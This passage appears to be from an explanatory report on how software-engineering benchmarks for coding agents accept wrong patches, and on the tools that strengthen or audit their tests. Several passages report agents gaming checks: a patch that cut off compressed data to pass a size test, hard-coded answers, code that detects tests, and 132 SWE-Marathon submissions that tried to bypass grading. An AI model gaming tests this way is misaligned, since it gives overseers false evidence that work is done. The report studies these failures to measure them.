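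The grade does not separate wrong patches from those that only fall short of the project's standards. One task asks for a helper function to print warnings throughout a C++ program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output is the same, but the patch fails the maintainer's criteria because a later change to the helper could send the lines to different places. That is a reasonable objection in a code review, but the patch gets the same zero as one that does not work at all. Readers need the results for each criterion to tell the two apart.

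Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, keeps this method, but its tasks have 43% more blocking criteria and its reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for lesser faults, so these scores are not merge rates, and the share of Opus 5.5's patches that cleared every blocker must be at least 45.5%.

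Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, if the description reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, the agent should fix both. These criteria catch incomplete patches that ordinary hidden tests would accept, but they also bring back the problem of requirements that the description does not state. Cognition says an agent can infer these requirements from the instructions and the existing code. Reviewers in the audits of overly strict tests disagreed about whether an agent could make such inferences.

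Outsiders cannot easily check how well the maintainers made that judgment. When Lu and colleagues introduced the benchmark, they had no plans to publish the tasks because they wanted to avoid contamination. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* includes a separate implementation with three attempts at each of 132 tasks. This gives an independent measurement of the scores, but it does not let other engineers read the criteria and dispute them.

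A patch can be wrong even if a maintainer approved it. When Cognition reviewed its tasks, it often found that the merged solutions mishandled unusual cases, and an automated check found a security vulnerability in one of them. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution now differs from the code the project accepted.

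## Adding tests to the benchmark

An auditor who reads passing patches has to start again with every new agent, whereas a better hidden test, once written, can be run on every later submission. Several research groups have therefore built tools that look for gaps in a benchmark's tests and use a language model to write new tests to fill them.

Extra tests can never raise a score. A patch has to pass every test, so giving the same patches more tests either leaves the number of passes unchanged or lowers it, as Wu, Feng and colleagues point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). A lower score is therefore not proof that the old tests were weak. In the terms used earlier, R = C − F + P, new tests are meant to reduce the false passes P, but they can also increase the false failures F. If P′ and F′ are the shares after the change, then

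drop in score = (P − P′) + (F′ − F).

The auditor sees only the total and has to find out how much of it comes from each part.

### EvalPlus and single functions

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, introduced this kind of repair with a tool called EvalPlus. They applied it to HumanEval, 164 exercises that each require a model to complete one Python function. For each exercise, ChatGPT wrote about 30 inputs, and a program then altered them according to their type, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. EvalPlus ran every input through both the model's function and the reference solution and compared the outputs, a method called differential testing.

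The average number of tests per exercise rose from 9.6 to 764.1, and GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. One exercise asks for the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's function sorted the common elements and then put them into a set, which doesn't preserve order. The function passed the original tests because its results for those inputs happened to come out sorted.

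The method relies on correct reference solutions, but Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One treated December 31 as an invalid date because a pair of brackets was missing. Liu and colleagues rewrote and tested all the reference solutions before using them. For 83 of the exercises, they also wrote conditions to exclude invalid inputs, because two correct functions may behave differently on those inputs.

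Altering inputs works when a task is a single function that takes a value and returns another. A bug in a large project may involve several files, and a test for it may have to import other parts of the project and set up data. Yu, Zhu and colleagues note that EvalPlus also can't decide where in a repository a new test belongs. They built UTBoost to solve both problems.

### UTBoost: comparing passing patches with the reference patch

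UTBoost uses GPT-4o to narrow down the location of a new test before writing it:

1. **File.** The model receives the issue, the existing hidden tests and a tree of the repository's files. It names the three files most likely to need changes.
2. **Function or class.** It sees those files reduced to the headers of their functions and classes, and picks the relevant ones.
3. **Line.** It reads the full code of those functions and chooses the lines where a test should go.
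4. **Test.** It receives those lines, with ten more on either side, and writes new tests along with any imports they need. UTBoost repeats this step 61 times per task, mostly at settings that make the model's output more varied.

UTBoost then runs the new tests on the reference patch and on every agent's patch that passed the old tests. If the results differ, it flags the task. Two of the researchers read the tests and patches for each flagged task and decided whether the original tests were too weak.

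This comparison is a form of intramorphic testing. *Intramorphic Testing* (Rigger and Su, 2022) proposed the method as a way around the test oracle problem. A developer changes one component of a program in a way that should have a known effect on the output, and checks for that effect. For example, reversing the comparison in a sorting function should reverse the sorted list. If it doesn't, one of the two versions has a bug. UTBoost uses a special case, replacing the reference patch with an agent's patch, which should leave the test results unchanged. This is close to ordinary differential testing, and in both methods a difference in results doesn't show which version is wrong.

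The task `seaborn-3010`, for example, is to make `PolyFit` handle missing data. `PolyFit` fits a curve to pairs of x and y values and is part of Seaborn, a Python library for drawing statistical charts. The hidden test, which Zhu and colleagues reproduce, blanks out five whole rows, so x and y are always missing together. An IBM agent, SWE-1.0, submitted a patch that removes missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if their lengths differ. The lengths match on the hidden test, so the patch passes. UTBoost added a test in which only x has missing values. The reference patch handles this case, but IBM's patch raises the error.

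Even the stronger test, which has missing values only in x, doesn't catch one bug in IBM's patch. If one row lacks x and a different row lacks y, the patch removes one value from each variable. The lengths still match, so no error appears, and the function fits its curve to mismatched pairs.

UTBoost found weak tests in 36 tasks, 23 of them in SWE-bench Lite and 26 in SWE-bench Verified (13 are in both). The new tests rejected 170 of the 599 agent patches that had passed on the Lite tasks and 92 of the 584 that had passed on the Verified tasks. Parser corrections added six false passes on Lite and 77 on Verified, bringing the totals to 176 and 169, or 345 altogether. On Lite, most of the patches affected by the parser corrections also failed the new tests.

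These corrections changed the rank of 18 of the 44 entries on the Lite leaderboard and 11 of the 45 on Verified. The leader on Verified, Amazon Q Developer, lost seven passes and the runner-up, devlo, lost three, which left both at 53.6%. Ranks changed easily because many entries had similar scores. Two agents on Lite, Moatless Tools and Honeycomb, had tied at 38.33% and swapped places when one lost five passes and the other lost two. No entry on Lite lost more than eight passes, or 2.7 percentage points.

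UTBoost can find a weak test only if some agent has already passed the task with a patch that behaves differently from the reference patch. At the time, agents had solved 81.6% of the tasks in Verified, so UTBoost could not examine the rest. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) objects that this makes judgments of the benchmark depend on which agents people happen to have submitted.

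### SWE-ABS: finding code that the tests never run

SWE-ABS, a later tool from a team with the same lead researcher, Boxi Yu, works from the reference patch, so it can find gaps without an agent's patch. Yu, Cao and colleagues split the process into two stages, both using GPT-5.

In the first stage, the model receives the issue, the reference patch and the hidden tests, and writes more tests that cover unusual cases. Because it has seen the reference patch, it may write tests that only that patch can pass. It therefore checks its tests for details the issue doesn't require, such as the exact wording of an error message or the order of a list, and makes those tests more general.

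Yu, Cao and colleagues show this step on a task from the astronomy library Astropy, in which an error message names the wrong column of a table. One generated test required the whole message word for word. The revised test requires only the names of the two columns and the words "expected", "found" and "first column". It could still reject a clear message with different wording, but this makes little difference here because the original hidden test already requires an exact message.

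Next, SWE-ABS looks for code that the patch affects but the tests don't run. It finds this code with program slicing, which follows the flow of values and decisions through a program. Starting from the changed lines, it traces backward to the code that affects them and forward to the code they affect. It normally stays within the same function or class, which keeps the analysis fast but misses effects elsewhere in the project.

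Coverage is the share of these relevant lines that the tests run:

coverage = (relevant lines that the tests run) / (all relevant lines).

SWE-ABS gives the model a list of the lines that its tests missed and asks for tests that reach them.

A test can run a line without checking what the line does. The hidden test for `django-10973`, the database-password task described earlier, runs the line that converts the password to text, so coverage counts that line as tested. But the only password the test uses is already text, so the test would pass without the conversion.

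### Wrong patches written on purpose

Mutation testing can expose a gap like this one. In its traditional form, a tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small error, such as `<` in place of `<=`. These copies are called mutants. A test that fails on a mutant "kills" it, and the mutants that survive show which errors the tests would miss.

In its second stage, SWE-ABS asks the model to write the mutants, each a version of the reference patch that handles the issue wrongly but still passes the tests, and to explain why the tests still pass. For `django-10973`, removing the conversion to text would produce such a mutant. The strengthened test uses a numeric password. The reference patch passes it, and the 25 agent patches without the conversion fail.

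Another mutant comes from an Astropy task about a file format in which `NO` marks a missing value. According to the issue, capitalization shouldn't matter. The mutant accepts `NO` and `no` but not `No`, and it passed because the tests used only the first two.

Some mutants turn out to be equivalent, meaning that they behave just like the reference patch. SWE-ABS asks for three judgments from language models on whether each mutant is equivalent and whether it is relevant to the issue, and goes with the majority. On a random sample of 100 mutants, its judgments of equivalence matched a human's 98% of the time. It then acts on two kinds of mismatch:

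- If a wrong mutant passes, the tests are too weak. The model writes a test that the reference patch passes and the mutant fails.
- If an equivalent mutant fails, a test is too strict. The model loosens it until both versions pass.

The check for overly strict tests is probably the weaker one. The model's task is to write wrong patches, so it produces equivalent mutants only by accident, and these may be nearly identical to the reference patch. In Yu, Cao and colleagues' example, the mutant differs only by a missing comment, which no ordinary test would detect. A test that wrongly rejects a different approach to the same problem could easily pass this check.

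Li and colleagues take more care over this in PROBE, a similar tool. It rewrites code without changing its behavior and rejects any new test whose result changes. A language model also screens the tests for details specific to the reference patch.

### How far the scores fell

Yu, Cao and colleagues collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 agents ranked highest on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). At least one patch failed on 251 of the 500 tasks, and the paper counts those tasks as "strengthened".

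The top agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. All 30 agents changed rank. As with UTBoost, the scores were close together, with only 8.4 points between first place and thirtieth, so ranks were likely to change even if the new tests changed the agents' scores by only slightly different amounts.

The results after each stage show which parts of the method had the most effect:

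| Tests | Tasks strengthened | Average drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 | 0.70 points |
| SWE-ABS, initial tests only | 190 | 10.34 points |
| SWE-ABS, with coverage | 198 | 11.30 points |
| SWE-ABS, with coverage and mutants | 251 | 14.56 points |

The initial tests account for 71% of the final drop. Coverage added only eight tasks and about one point, while mutants added 53 tasks and more than three points. Most of the advantage over UTBoost therefore came before SWE-ABS used slicing, coverage or mutants. The most likely reasons are that SWE-ABS used a newer model and showed it the reference patch, which UTBoost doesn't show to its test generator.

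An experiment with EvalPlus also suggests that coverage is a poor guide to a test's strength. Liu and colleagues shrank their large test suite in three ways, each time keeping only the tests needed to preserve one property. Choosing tests by the mistakes that models actually make worked best. GPT-4 originally scored 88.4%, and the full suite lowered that to 76.2%. It scored 86.0% with the tests needed for full coverage, 82.9% with those needed to kill the same mutants, and 78.7% with those needed to reject other models' wrong answers. All three reduced suites were of similar size, at 11 to 14 tests per exercise.

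Yu, Cao and colleagues also ran the strengthened tests on 29 models in a simple agent that works only through the command line. The results help show whether stronger models have a larger share of wrong patches among their passes, which the manual audit of GPT-4 left open. Every model lost between 21% and 34% of its passes. Claude Opus 4.5, the highest scorer, lost 22%, GPT-4o lost 28% and GPT-5 nano lost 34%. Stronger models didn't lose a larger share of their passes, though they lost more points because they had more passes to begin with.

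SWE-ABS cost $2.50 per task, or $1,250 for all of Verified, and took an average of 18.5 minutes per task. UTBoost cost $1.60 per task. Neither figure includes the time people spent checking the results. SWE-ABS also works with the open model GLM-4.7 in place of GPT-5. On 50 random tasks, each model strengthened 31, but the average drop was smaller with GLM-4.7 (15.9 points) than with GPT-5 (19.4).

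### Tests that only the reference patch can pass

The drop of 14.56 points measures false passes only if the new tests don't reject correct patches. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found that 53 tasks had tests tied to details of the reference patch.

One of the 53 comes from the testing tool pytest, which crashed under a strict Python setting when printing a parameter made of raw bytes. The developers fixed the crash with an existing function that formats such values safely, and set its maximum length to 42 characters. The issue doesn't mention a length, and the function's default is 240. A generated test required the output to fit in 42 characters, so a patch that fixed the crash but kept the default could fail. The automatic step for removing such details missed this one.

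Yu, Cao and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 10.6%, which is a share of tasks (53 out of 500). Wu and colleagues point out that it doesn't give the proportion of valid patches that the tests reject. Each task can have up to 30 passing patches, and an overly strict test may reject all of them or none. The rate also doesn't apply to the final test suite, because Yu, Cao and colleagues revised or removed the faulty tests before they calculated their main results.

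When Yu, Cao and colleagues leave out the 53 tasks, 206 strengthened tasks and 1,683 rejected patches remain, and the average drop is 11.22 points. The 53 tasks are about a tenth of the benchmark but account for 501 of the 2,184 rejections, or 23%, even after correction. If any overly strict tests remain, they are most likely in these tasks. For an auditor who wants a cautious estimate, 11.2 points is therefore a better starting point than 14.6.

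To estimate how many correct patches the final suite rejects, someone would have to judge a random sample of the rejected patches against their instructions. Yu, Cao and colleagues read 100 rejected patches, but they used them to classify mistakes. They labeled 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, with the rest spread over smaller categories. Their later conference slides revise the breakdown to 46% logic errors and 29% incomplete fixes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.67. Neither breakdown has a category for correct patches that the tests wrongly rejected, so the analysis doesn't show how many of the rejections were justified.

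The published examples include some clear errors:

- In Django's administration pages, a "Save as new" button should appear for users who have permission to add records. An agent required permission to change records as well, which hides the button from some of the people it is meant for.
- Sphinx, the documentation generator, has to turn Python's internal representation of code back into text. An agent's patch turns `A[()]` into `A[]`, which is not valid Python.

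The total of 2,184 also includes more debatable rejections, such as those of the Django password patches.

Li and colleagues used PROBE on the same benchmark. At least one mutant passed the hidden tests on 77% of the tasks, but PROBE produced tests that met all its conditions for only 211 tasks, or 42%. Its 1,014 new tests lowered the scores of the ten best agents by 4.2% to 9.0%, while the first ten agents in the SWE-ABS comparison lost 10.8 to 17.2 points. PROBE's drop may be smaller because its stricter checks removed tests that would have rejected correct patches, or because it missed some real errors. Either way, the effect of adding tests to SWE-bench Verified depends heavily on who writes them.

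Some of the weaknesses are beyond dispute, as one of PROBE's examples shows. An issue asks for a change in the output of Django's `escape()` function, which makes text safe to display on a web page. Another function, `urlize()`, turns web addresses into links and has to undo the escaping first. The reference patch updates both functions, but an agent's patch updated only `escape()`, so `urlize()` still handled the old format. The agent's patch passes the hidden test, which checks only `escape()`, but fails PROBE's test, which runs the two functions together. The patch is wrong however one reads the issue, because it breaks a function that used to work.

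Evidence from other benchmarks suggests that it is difficult to generate tests that judge unfamiliar patches correctly. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran SWE-ABS on three newer benchmarks and audited the results patch by patch. The audit confirmed only 50.4% of SWE-ABS's rejections, and SWE-ABS caught only 9.9% of the patches that the audit found faulty. *SWEPatchTest* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 12 coding-agent setups as test writers on 619 tasks with 82,579 candidate patches. A setup succeeds at a task only if its tests reproduce the issue, accept every sampled correct patch and reject every sampled wrong one. The best setup succeeded on 9.21% of the tasks, although its tests failed on the old code and passed with the reference patch on 59.29%.

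The 9.21% figure is based on a strict criterion, since a single misjudged patch makes the whole task count as a failure. The labels also come from each benchmark's official tests, so a generated test is marked wrong when it correctly rejects a bad patch that the official tests accepted. Still, the gap between the two numbers shows that an auditor learns little from confirming that a new test accepts the reference patch.

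Wu and colleagues recommend checking both how many wrong patches the new tests reject and how many correct ones they accept. The second check requires correct patches that differ from the reference patch. An auditor could use patches that passed the original tests and that human readers have already accepted, or alternative solutions written by a project's maintainers. If any of these patches fails a new test, that is a reason to revise the test.

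### Why UTBoost has two different counts

Yu, Cao and colleagues say that SWE-ABS strengthened 251 tasks, 25.1 times as many as the 10 that UTBoost strengthened. But the UTBoost paper had reported 26 tasks with weak tests in the same benchmark.

The two counts use different patches. UTBoost examined the patches on the leaderboard in December 2024, when the best agent scored 55%. Yu, Cao and colleagues tested the 30 best agents a year later and counted a task only if at least one of those agents' patches passed the original tests but failed the added ones. Most of UTBoost's 26 tasks had no such patch. The newer agents had probably stopped making the mistakes that UTBoost's tests catch, but those tests still cover behavior that the original ones didn't.

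The number of strengthened tasks therefore depends partly on the agents. A task with a serious gap in its tests is counted only once an agent makes the corresponding mistake, and a task can be counted because a new test wrongly rejects a single correct patch. This also affects the cost comparison. Yu, Cao and colleagues put the cost per strengthened task at $4.98 for SWE-ABS and $80 for UTBoost, but UTBoost's own count of 26 would put its cost at about $31.

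SWE-ABS rejects 2,184 recent patches, while UTBoost rejects 105. These counts don't measure how much better SWE-ABS's tests are at telling correct patches from wrong ones, because they include any correct patches the tests wrongly rejected.

### Harder tasks did not have stronger tests

Yu, Cao and colleagues checked whether a benchmark on which agents score poorly has stricter tests. They used SWE-Bench Pro, where the best agent at the time scored 45.89%. They drew 150 tasks, balanced by programming language, from those that at least one agent had passed, and strengthened the tests in the same way.

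On 97 of the 150 Pro tasks (64.7%), at least one patch that had passed the original tests failed the added ones, and scores fell by an average of 16.46 points. Both figures are higher than on Verified. This makes sense because the tests in both benchmarks come from the original developers, and Pro's tasks are harder mainly because they need larger changes, which involve more behavior that those tests might not check.

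The comparison doesn't show that Pro's tests are weaker. A task that no agent has passed can't count as strengthened, and the Pro sample excluded such tasks while the Verified total included them. If agents had passed 450 of the 500 Verified tasks, for example, counting only those would raise its rate from 50.2% to 56%. On the other hand, Pro had patches from only 13 agents, compared with 30 for Verified, so there were fewer chances for a patch to fail.

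Overly strict new tests may also have inflated the Pro figures. Yu, Cao and colleagues describe their manual inspection only for Verified. If such tests were as common in Pro as in Verified, about 16 of the 150 tasks would have tests tied to the reference patch.

The tests SWE-ABS added exposed at least one false pass, or wrongly rejected a correct patch, on 49 of 65 Python tasks, 30 of 48 in Go and 16 of 26 in JavaScript, but only 2 of 11 in TypeScript. The TypeScript sample is too small to tell whether the original TypeScript tests were better or SWE-ABS was worse at finding their gaps.

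## Testing each submitted patch against the task's requirements

Tests written before anyone submits a patch can catch only the mistakes their writers expected. One DeepSWE task involves saving compressed snapshots of running programs, and a hidden test checks that one snapshot is smaller than another. Yao and colleagues describe a patch that guarantees this by cutting off the end of the compressed data. The patch passed, although the result is no longer a valid compressed file. A test that decompresses the snapshot would expose the fault, but a test writer has little reason to add one before seeing a patch like this.

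SWE-ABS writes wrong patches of its own to anticipate such mistakes. An auditor can instead read each submission first and write tests for its weaknesses. This takes work for every patch, and the auditor still has to decide whether a failed test shows an error or just a different design.

### Comparing a patch with the reference patch

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined the 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. They first ran every existing test file in each repository. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something that another file tests. In the full run, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed a test that the reference patch passed. In one of these patches, an agent had written a function to encode Django's session data in an older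 format, but Django's existing decoder could not read the output.

To find errors that no existing test covers, they built a tool called PatchDiff, which uses differential testing:

1. It finds the functions through which existing tests reach the changed code, and picks up to ten with the most direct connection to it.
2. For each function, GPT-4o mini receives both patches, the relevant code and an example of how an existing test calls the function. It writes ten test files, each meant to pass with one patch and fail with the other.
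3. If a test fails with both patches, the model gets up to two chances to repair it.
4. PatchDiff runs each remaining test 20 times on each patch. It keeps a test only if one patch passes all 20 times and the other fails at least once.

The method predates coding agents. Jarmak describes a 2019 study in which Ye and colleagues generated random tests from human reference patches and used them to assess 638 patches from 14 older repair systems.

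PatchDiff found a difference in behavior for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). The true share is probably higher, because PatchDiff flagged only 45 of the 68 patches that the existing tests had already shown to be wrong.

In the SymPy task `sympy-22714`, for example, PatchDiff found a difference between the reference patch and an agent's patch. SymPy's `Point2D` represents a point on a plane and rejects imaginary coordinates. Because of a faulty check, it also rejected real numbers when automatic evaluation was off. The reference patch fixes the check. The agent's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off, which stops the false errors but also allows points with imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff generated a test that tries to create such a point, and it raises the expected error with the reference patch but not with the agent's.

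### Differences that are not errors

Wang and colleagues then judged a sample of 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They found that 22 (28.6%) were certainly wrong and 4 were certainly correct. They could not decide about the other 51 because the issues did not make clear which behavior was right.

In a task from Matplotlib, a charting library, a user reported that saving a figure to a file crashed because the program tried to save the figure's canvas, the object that displays it on screen. An agent's patch leaves the canvas out of the saved copy, so a figure loaded from the file has none. With the reference patch, the canvas is still accessible after loading. A test can easily detect this difference, but the issue asks only that saving work, so the difference alone doesn't show that the agent's patch is wrong.

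Sometimes the agent's patch is better than the reference patch. Python writes a tuple (a fixed list of values) with one item as `(1,)`, but SymPy's code generator left out the comma. The reference patch for `sympy-23262` adds a comma before the closing parenthesis of every tuple, so an empty tuple becomes `(,)`, which is not valid Python. An agent's patch adds the comma only when there is exactly one item, so it writes an empty tuple as `()`. A differential test on an empty tuple would report this difference, even though the bug is in the reference patch.

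Wu and colleagues suggest treating a difference as strong evidence of an error when the task allows the input and the expected result follows from the requirement. The `Point2D` test meets both conditions, but in the Matplotlib case the expected result doesn't follow from the requirement.

Patches that make more changes than the reference patch deserve a close look. In the sample, extra changes caused the difference in 21 of the 77 patches, and faulty extra changes accounted for 8 of the 22 wrong patches. Most of the wrong patches fixed the reported problem, but half of them broke something else.

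Wang and colleagues estimate from this sample that 11.0% of all passing patches are wrong. They combine the 28.6% rate with the 23 known errors that PatchDiff missed, and count every undecided patch as correct. If all the undecided patches were wrong, their estimate would be about 31%. One researcher labeled the patches and consulted a second only on unclear cases, so there is no measure of how often two labelers would agree.

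### Tested, required and incidental behavior

PatchDiff leaves people to decide which differences matter. TestJack, the tool that Yao and colleagues built, tries to automate that decision as well. It starts from three sets of behavior: what the hidden tests check, what the task requires, and what the reference patch does. In a well-made task, each set contains the one before it:

tested ⊆ required ⊆ shown by the reference patch.

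The hidden tests check only part of what the task requires. The reference patch does everything required, but it also reflects choices that the task leaves open, which Yao and colleagues call incidental. In the Matplotlib task, keeping the canvas accessible after loading would be incidental if the issue leaves that choice to the developer.

A patch that passes the hidden tests can still be wrong about required behavior that they don't check, so that is where the auditor should look. Tests written only from the reference patch may demand incidental behavior. Tests written only from the problem statement may expect the wrong result, because nothing confirms that the author has worked out the right answer. TestJack therefore takes the requirement from the problem statement and uses the reference patch to check the expected result. It calls a test a witness test if:

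- it checks something that the problem statement requires, either explicitly or by implication;
- the reference patch passes it;
- the submitted patch fails it.

A test of Matplotlib's canvas would meet the second and third conditions, but whether it meets the first depends on how one reads the issue. The first condition is therefore the hardest to check automatically.

### How TestJack audits a run

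An audit agent using GPT-5.5 works inside the task's own environment and goes through five steps:

1. It builds three copies of the repository: one with the submitted patch, one with the reference patch and one unchanged. Tests that already pass on the unchanged copy are no evidence that the patch solved the problem.
2. It breaks the problem statement into a checklist of small requirements. For each one, it notes whether the hidden tests cover it and whether the patch implements it.
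3. It looks for likely faults. These include code that no hidden test runs, hard-coded answers, and code that behaves differently when it detects a test. It also uses mutation testing to find behavior that the hidden tests don't pin down.
4. For each suspected fault, it writes a test that must fail on the submitted patch and pass on the reference patch.
5. It writes a report that explains the fault, identifies the requirement it violates, and says why the hidden tests missed it.

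A second agent then reviews the new tests, using only the problem statement to decide what the task requires. It rejects tests that check for behavior the statement doesn't specify, such as an exact error message or a rule for unusual inputs. If the submitted patch fails at least one accepted test, TestJack counts the run as refuted.

In a SWE-Bench Pro task from the music server Navidrome, the agent has to store the locations of each album's image files. The instruction requires a new database column. GPT-5.6 Sol added the field to the program but never created the column, so the server can't save the data. The patch passed because the only graded test checks that scanning a folder finds the file `cover.jpg`, which doesn't require a database. TestJack's test runs Navidrome's database setup and looks for the column. Some of the repository's existing tests also fail on this patch, but the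 benchmark doesn't run them. Wang and colleagues' first check, running the whole test suite, would have caught this error with much less effort.

Another case needed new tests. Open Library lets users attach notes to books, and the task concerns moving notes from one record to another. If the destination already has a conflicting note, the program must keep both and report the number of failures. When there is a conflict, GPT-5.6 Sol's patch always reports one failure, regardless of how many notes conflict. The hidden test has only one conflict, so it doesn't catch this error. TestJack added a test with several conflicts.

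Yao and colleagues concede that this constant is not proof of cheating, because the instruction describes its example as recording "one failure". Two other tests give stronger evidence that the patch is wrong. They show that a single conflict prevents unrelated notes from moving, and that another function in the patched program still deletes notes it should keep.

### Sharing tests between runs

Auditing every run separately is expensive, and different agents often make the same mistake, so TestJack has a cheaper variant. Before seeing any submissions, an agent writes tests for requirements the hidden tests don't check. (According to the paper's main text, this agent reads the reference patch, but the published prompt does not include it.) TestJack then picks a random run that still passes, audits it in full, and tries any witness tests on the task's other remaining runs. In the experiment,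 it did this up to three times per task.

A DeepSWE task from httpx, a Python library for sending web requests, shows what each stage adds. The task is to build a new store for cookies, the small pieces of data that websites ask a browser or program to send back. The first stage produced nine tests, two of which caught errors and refuted 11 of the 42 passing runs. The instruction requires the store to work anywhere the library accepts cookies, but the hidden tests had used it only when creating a client. Nine runs failed when the store was used to send a single request.

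The three audits that followed produced four more tests, which refuted another 13 runs and left 18 unrefuted. One test came from a Claude Opus 4.8 patch that sent secure cookies over encrypted WebSocket connections, although the instruction allows them only over HTTPS. Another came from a GPT-5.5 patch that removed a dot from the end of a website's name and so accepted cookies it should have rejected. Someone reading only the instruction would be unlikely to think of either test.

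On the three benchmarks where Yao and colleagues tried the cheaper variant, the tests written in advance recovered 13.4% of the full audit's refutations alone and 72.4% when combined with the sampled audits. The cheaper variant cost $4,037, which is 84.6% less than the full audit, or about $1.40 per run compared with about $9.

*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) takes the opposite approach for programming contests. Its agents see the problem statement and one reference solution, but not the submissions they will test. They may miss an error that only the submitted code would suggest, but they can't tailor a test to make a particular submission fail. In TestJack's full audit, two patches with the same bug can receive different verdicts if the auditor notices the bug in only one. Running every accepted test on every patch for the task would remove that inconsistency.

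### What the full audit found

Yao and colleagues ran the full audit on 4,487 passing runs from five benchmarks. TestJack refuted 1,545 of them, or 34.4%. Counting those runs as failures would lower the overall resolve rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Passing runs | Refuted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 805 | 61 (7.6%) |
| SkillsBench | 13 | 55 | 10 (18.2%) |
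| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 751 | 219 (29.2%) |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) |
| SWE-Marathon | 2 | 28 | 15 (53.6%) |

The overall figure mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied 63% of the passing runs and 80% of the refutations. The other four benchmarks together have a refutation rate of 18.6%.

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro are the easiest to compare, because the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted every task twice with the same agent software. Its passing patches were almost four times as likely to be refuted on Pro as on Verified, probably in part because Pro's tasks require larger changes. DeepSWE's refutation rate was higher than Pro's, but its runs came from several models and different agent software, so the higher rate doesn't show that its tests are weaker.

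Engineers wrote DeepSWE's 113 tasks from scratch, with tests designed to accept any correct solution. Its developer, Datacurve, reported that the tests accept only 0.3% of wrong patches. Artificial Analysis then replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in mid-June 2026, according to The Decoder.

TestJack's verdicts imply a far higher rate. Of the 6,236 DeepSWE runs in the study, 3,388 failed the hidden tests. If all of those deserved to fail, the share of wrong patches that the tests accepted is

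1,240 / (1,240 + 3,388) ≈ 27%.

That is about 90 times Datacurve's figure. Both studies used language models to judge patches, but Datacurve asked a model whether each patch solved the problem, while TestJack's auditor searched for any requirement the patch might have missed. A cookie store that mishandles a final dot could easily pass the first check and fail the second. This difference in strictness may explain much of the gap, but the gap is so large that at least one of the figures is a poor estimate of how often DeepSWE accepts incorrect patches.

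*SWE-Marathon* has the highest rate but the least evidence for it. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) assembled its 20 projects, each of which they estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Before accepting a task, they confirmed that the reference solution passed and a do-nothing agent failed, and they had another agent look for ways to cheat. TestJack audited only two of these projects. One adds a set of instructions to a WebAssembly interpreter and has 31,767 test assertions. The other is a decompressor for the Zstandard format, graded by 43 comparisons of its output.

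Desai and colleagues had searched 1,300 runs for cheating and found 132 submissions that tried to bypass the checks, none of which passed. This doesn't contradict TestJack's result, because an honest attempt can also miss a requirement. But 28 passing runs on two tasks are weak evidence about the other 18 tasks.

### Testing TestJack's verdicts

Yao and colleagues do not report having people check the verdicts. They discuss several cases, but chosen examples can't show how often the verdicts are wrong. The paper's figures for the cheaper variant and for SWE-ABS measure how often each agrees with TestJack's full audit, so errors in that audit would make the figures misleading too.

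The two versions of TestJack often disagree. The published percentages imply roughly these counts for the 2,931 passing runs that both versions judged:

| | Refuted by full audit | Not refuted by full audit |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted by cheaper variant | 916 | 947 |
| Not refuted by cheaper variant | 349 | 719 |

The full audit and its cheaper variant agree on 56% of the runs, and chance alone would produce 48%. Cohen's kappa is about 0.15, which is very low for two versions of the same method. The cheaper variant recovered 72.4% of the full audit's refutations, but it refuted 63.6% of all the runs, so picking that many runs at random would have recovered about 63.6%.

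The same problem affects the comparison with SWE-ABS. The full audit confirmed only about half of SWE-ABS's rejections, but it refuted 43.2% of all the runs in that comparison, so it would have confirmed almost as many if SWE-ABS had rejected runs at random. This could mean that SWE-ABS rejects many correct patches or that the full audit misses many errors. Yao and colleagues' data aren't enough to tell which.

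The cheaper variant refuted 947 runs that the full audit did not. A witness test is supposed to check a requirement of the task, so any patch that fails it should be wrong, even if the test was written in response to a different patch. Either the full audit missed faults in these runs, or many of the accepted tests check for things the task doesn't require. Yao and colleagues mainly blame unclear instructions, which points to the second explanation. But the reviewer agent had approved most of these tests, and the 1,545 refutations in the full audit relied on the same kind of review. If the agent approved tests that were too strict here, some of those refutations may be wrong too.

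The share of wrong patches on these three benchmarks could be anywhere from 31% (refuted by both versions) to 75% (refuted by either), depending on which version is right about the disputed runs. Even that range assumes that the two versions are never both wrong about the same run. Having engineers judge a random sample from each of the four groups would narrow the range considerably. The 947 disputed runs should get the most attention, since they are the largest group.

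TestJack's design could lead it to reject correct patches or accept incorrect ones. The audit agent can read the reference patch while it writes tests, so the tests may require incidental details of that patch, and only the reviewer can remove those requirements. GPT-5.5 also audited patches that it had written. Wu and colleagues warn that a new test may share the misreading of the issue that produced the bad patch, which would let the patch pass.

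Models may also fail to find faults in code that looks nearly right. Salesforce built the VIBEPASS benchmark from 173 programming-contest examples to test this. A model has to decide whether a program has a hidden fault, write a test that exposes it, and repair the program. Salesforce concluded that the frontier models it tried could not do this reliably. GPT-5.5 may be better, and TestJack lets it run code and compare the results with a reference patch, but a patch that passes the audit could still be wrong.

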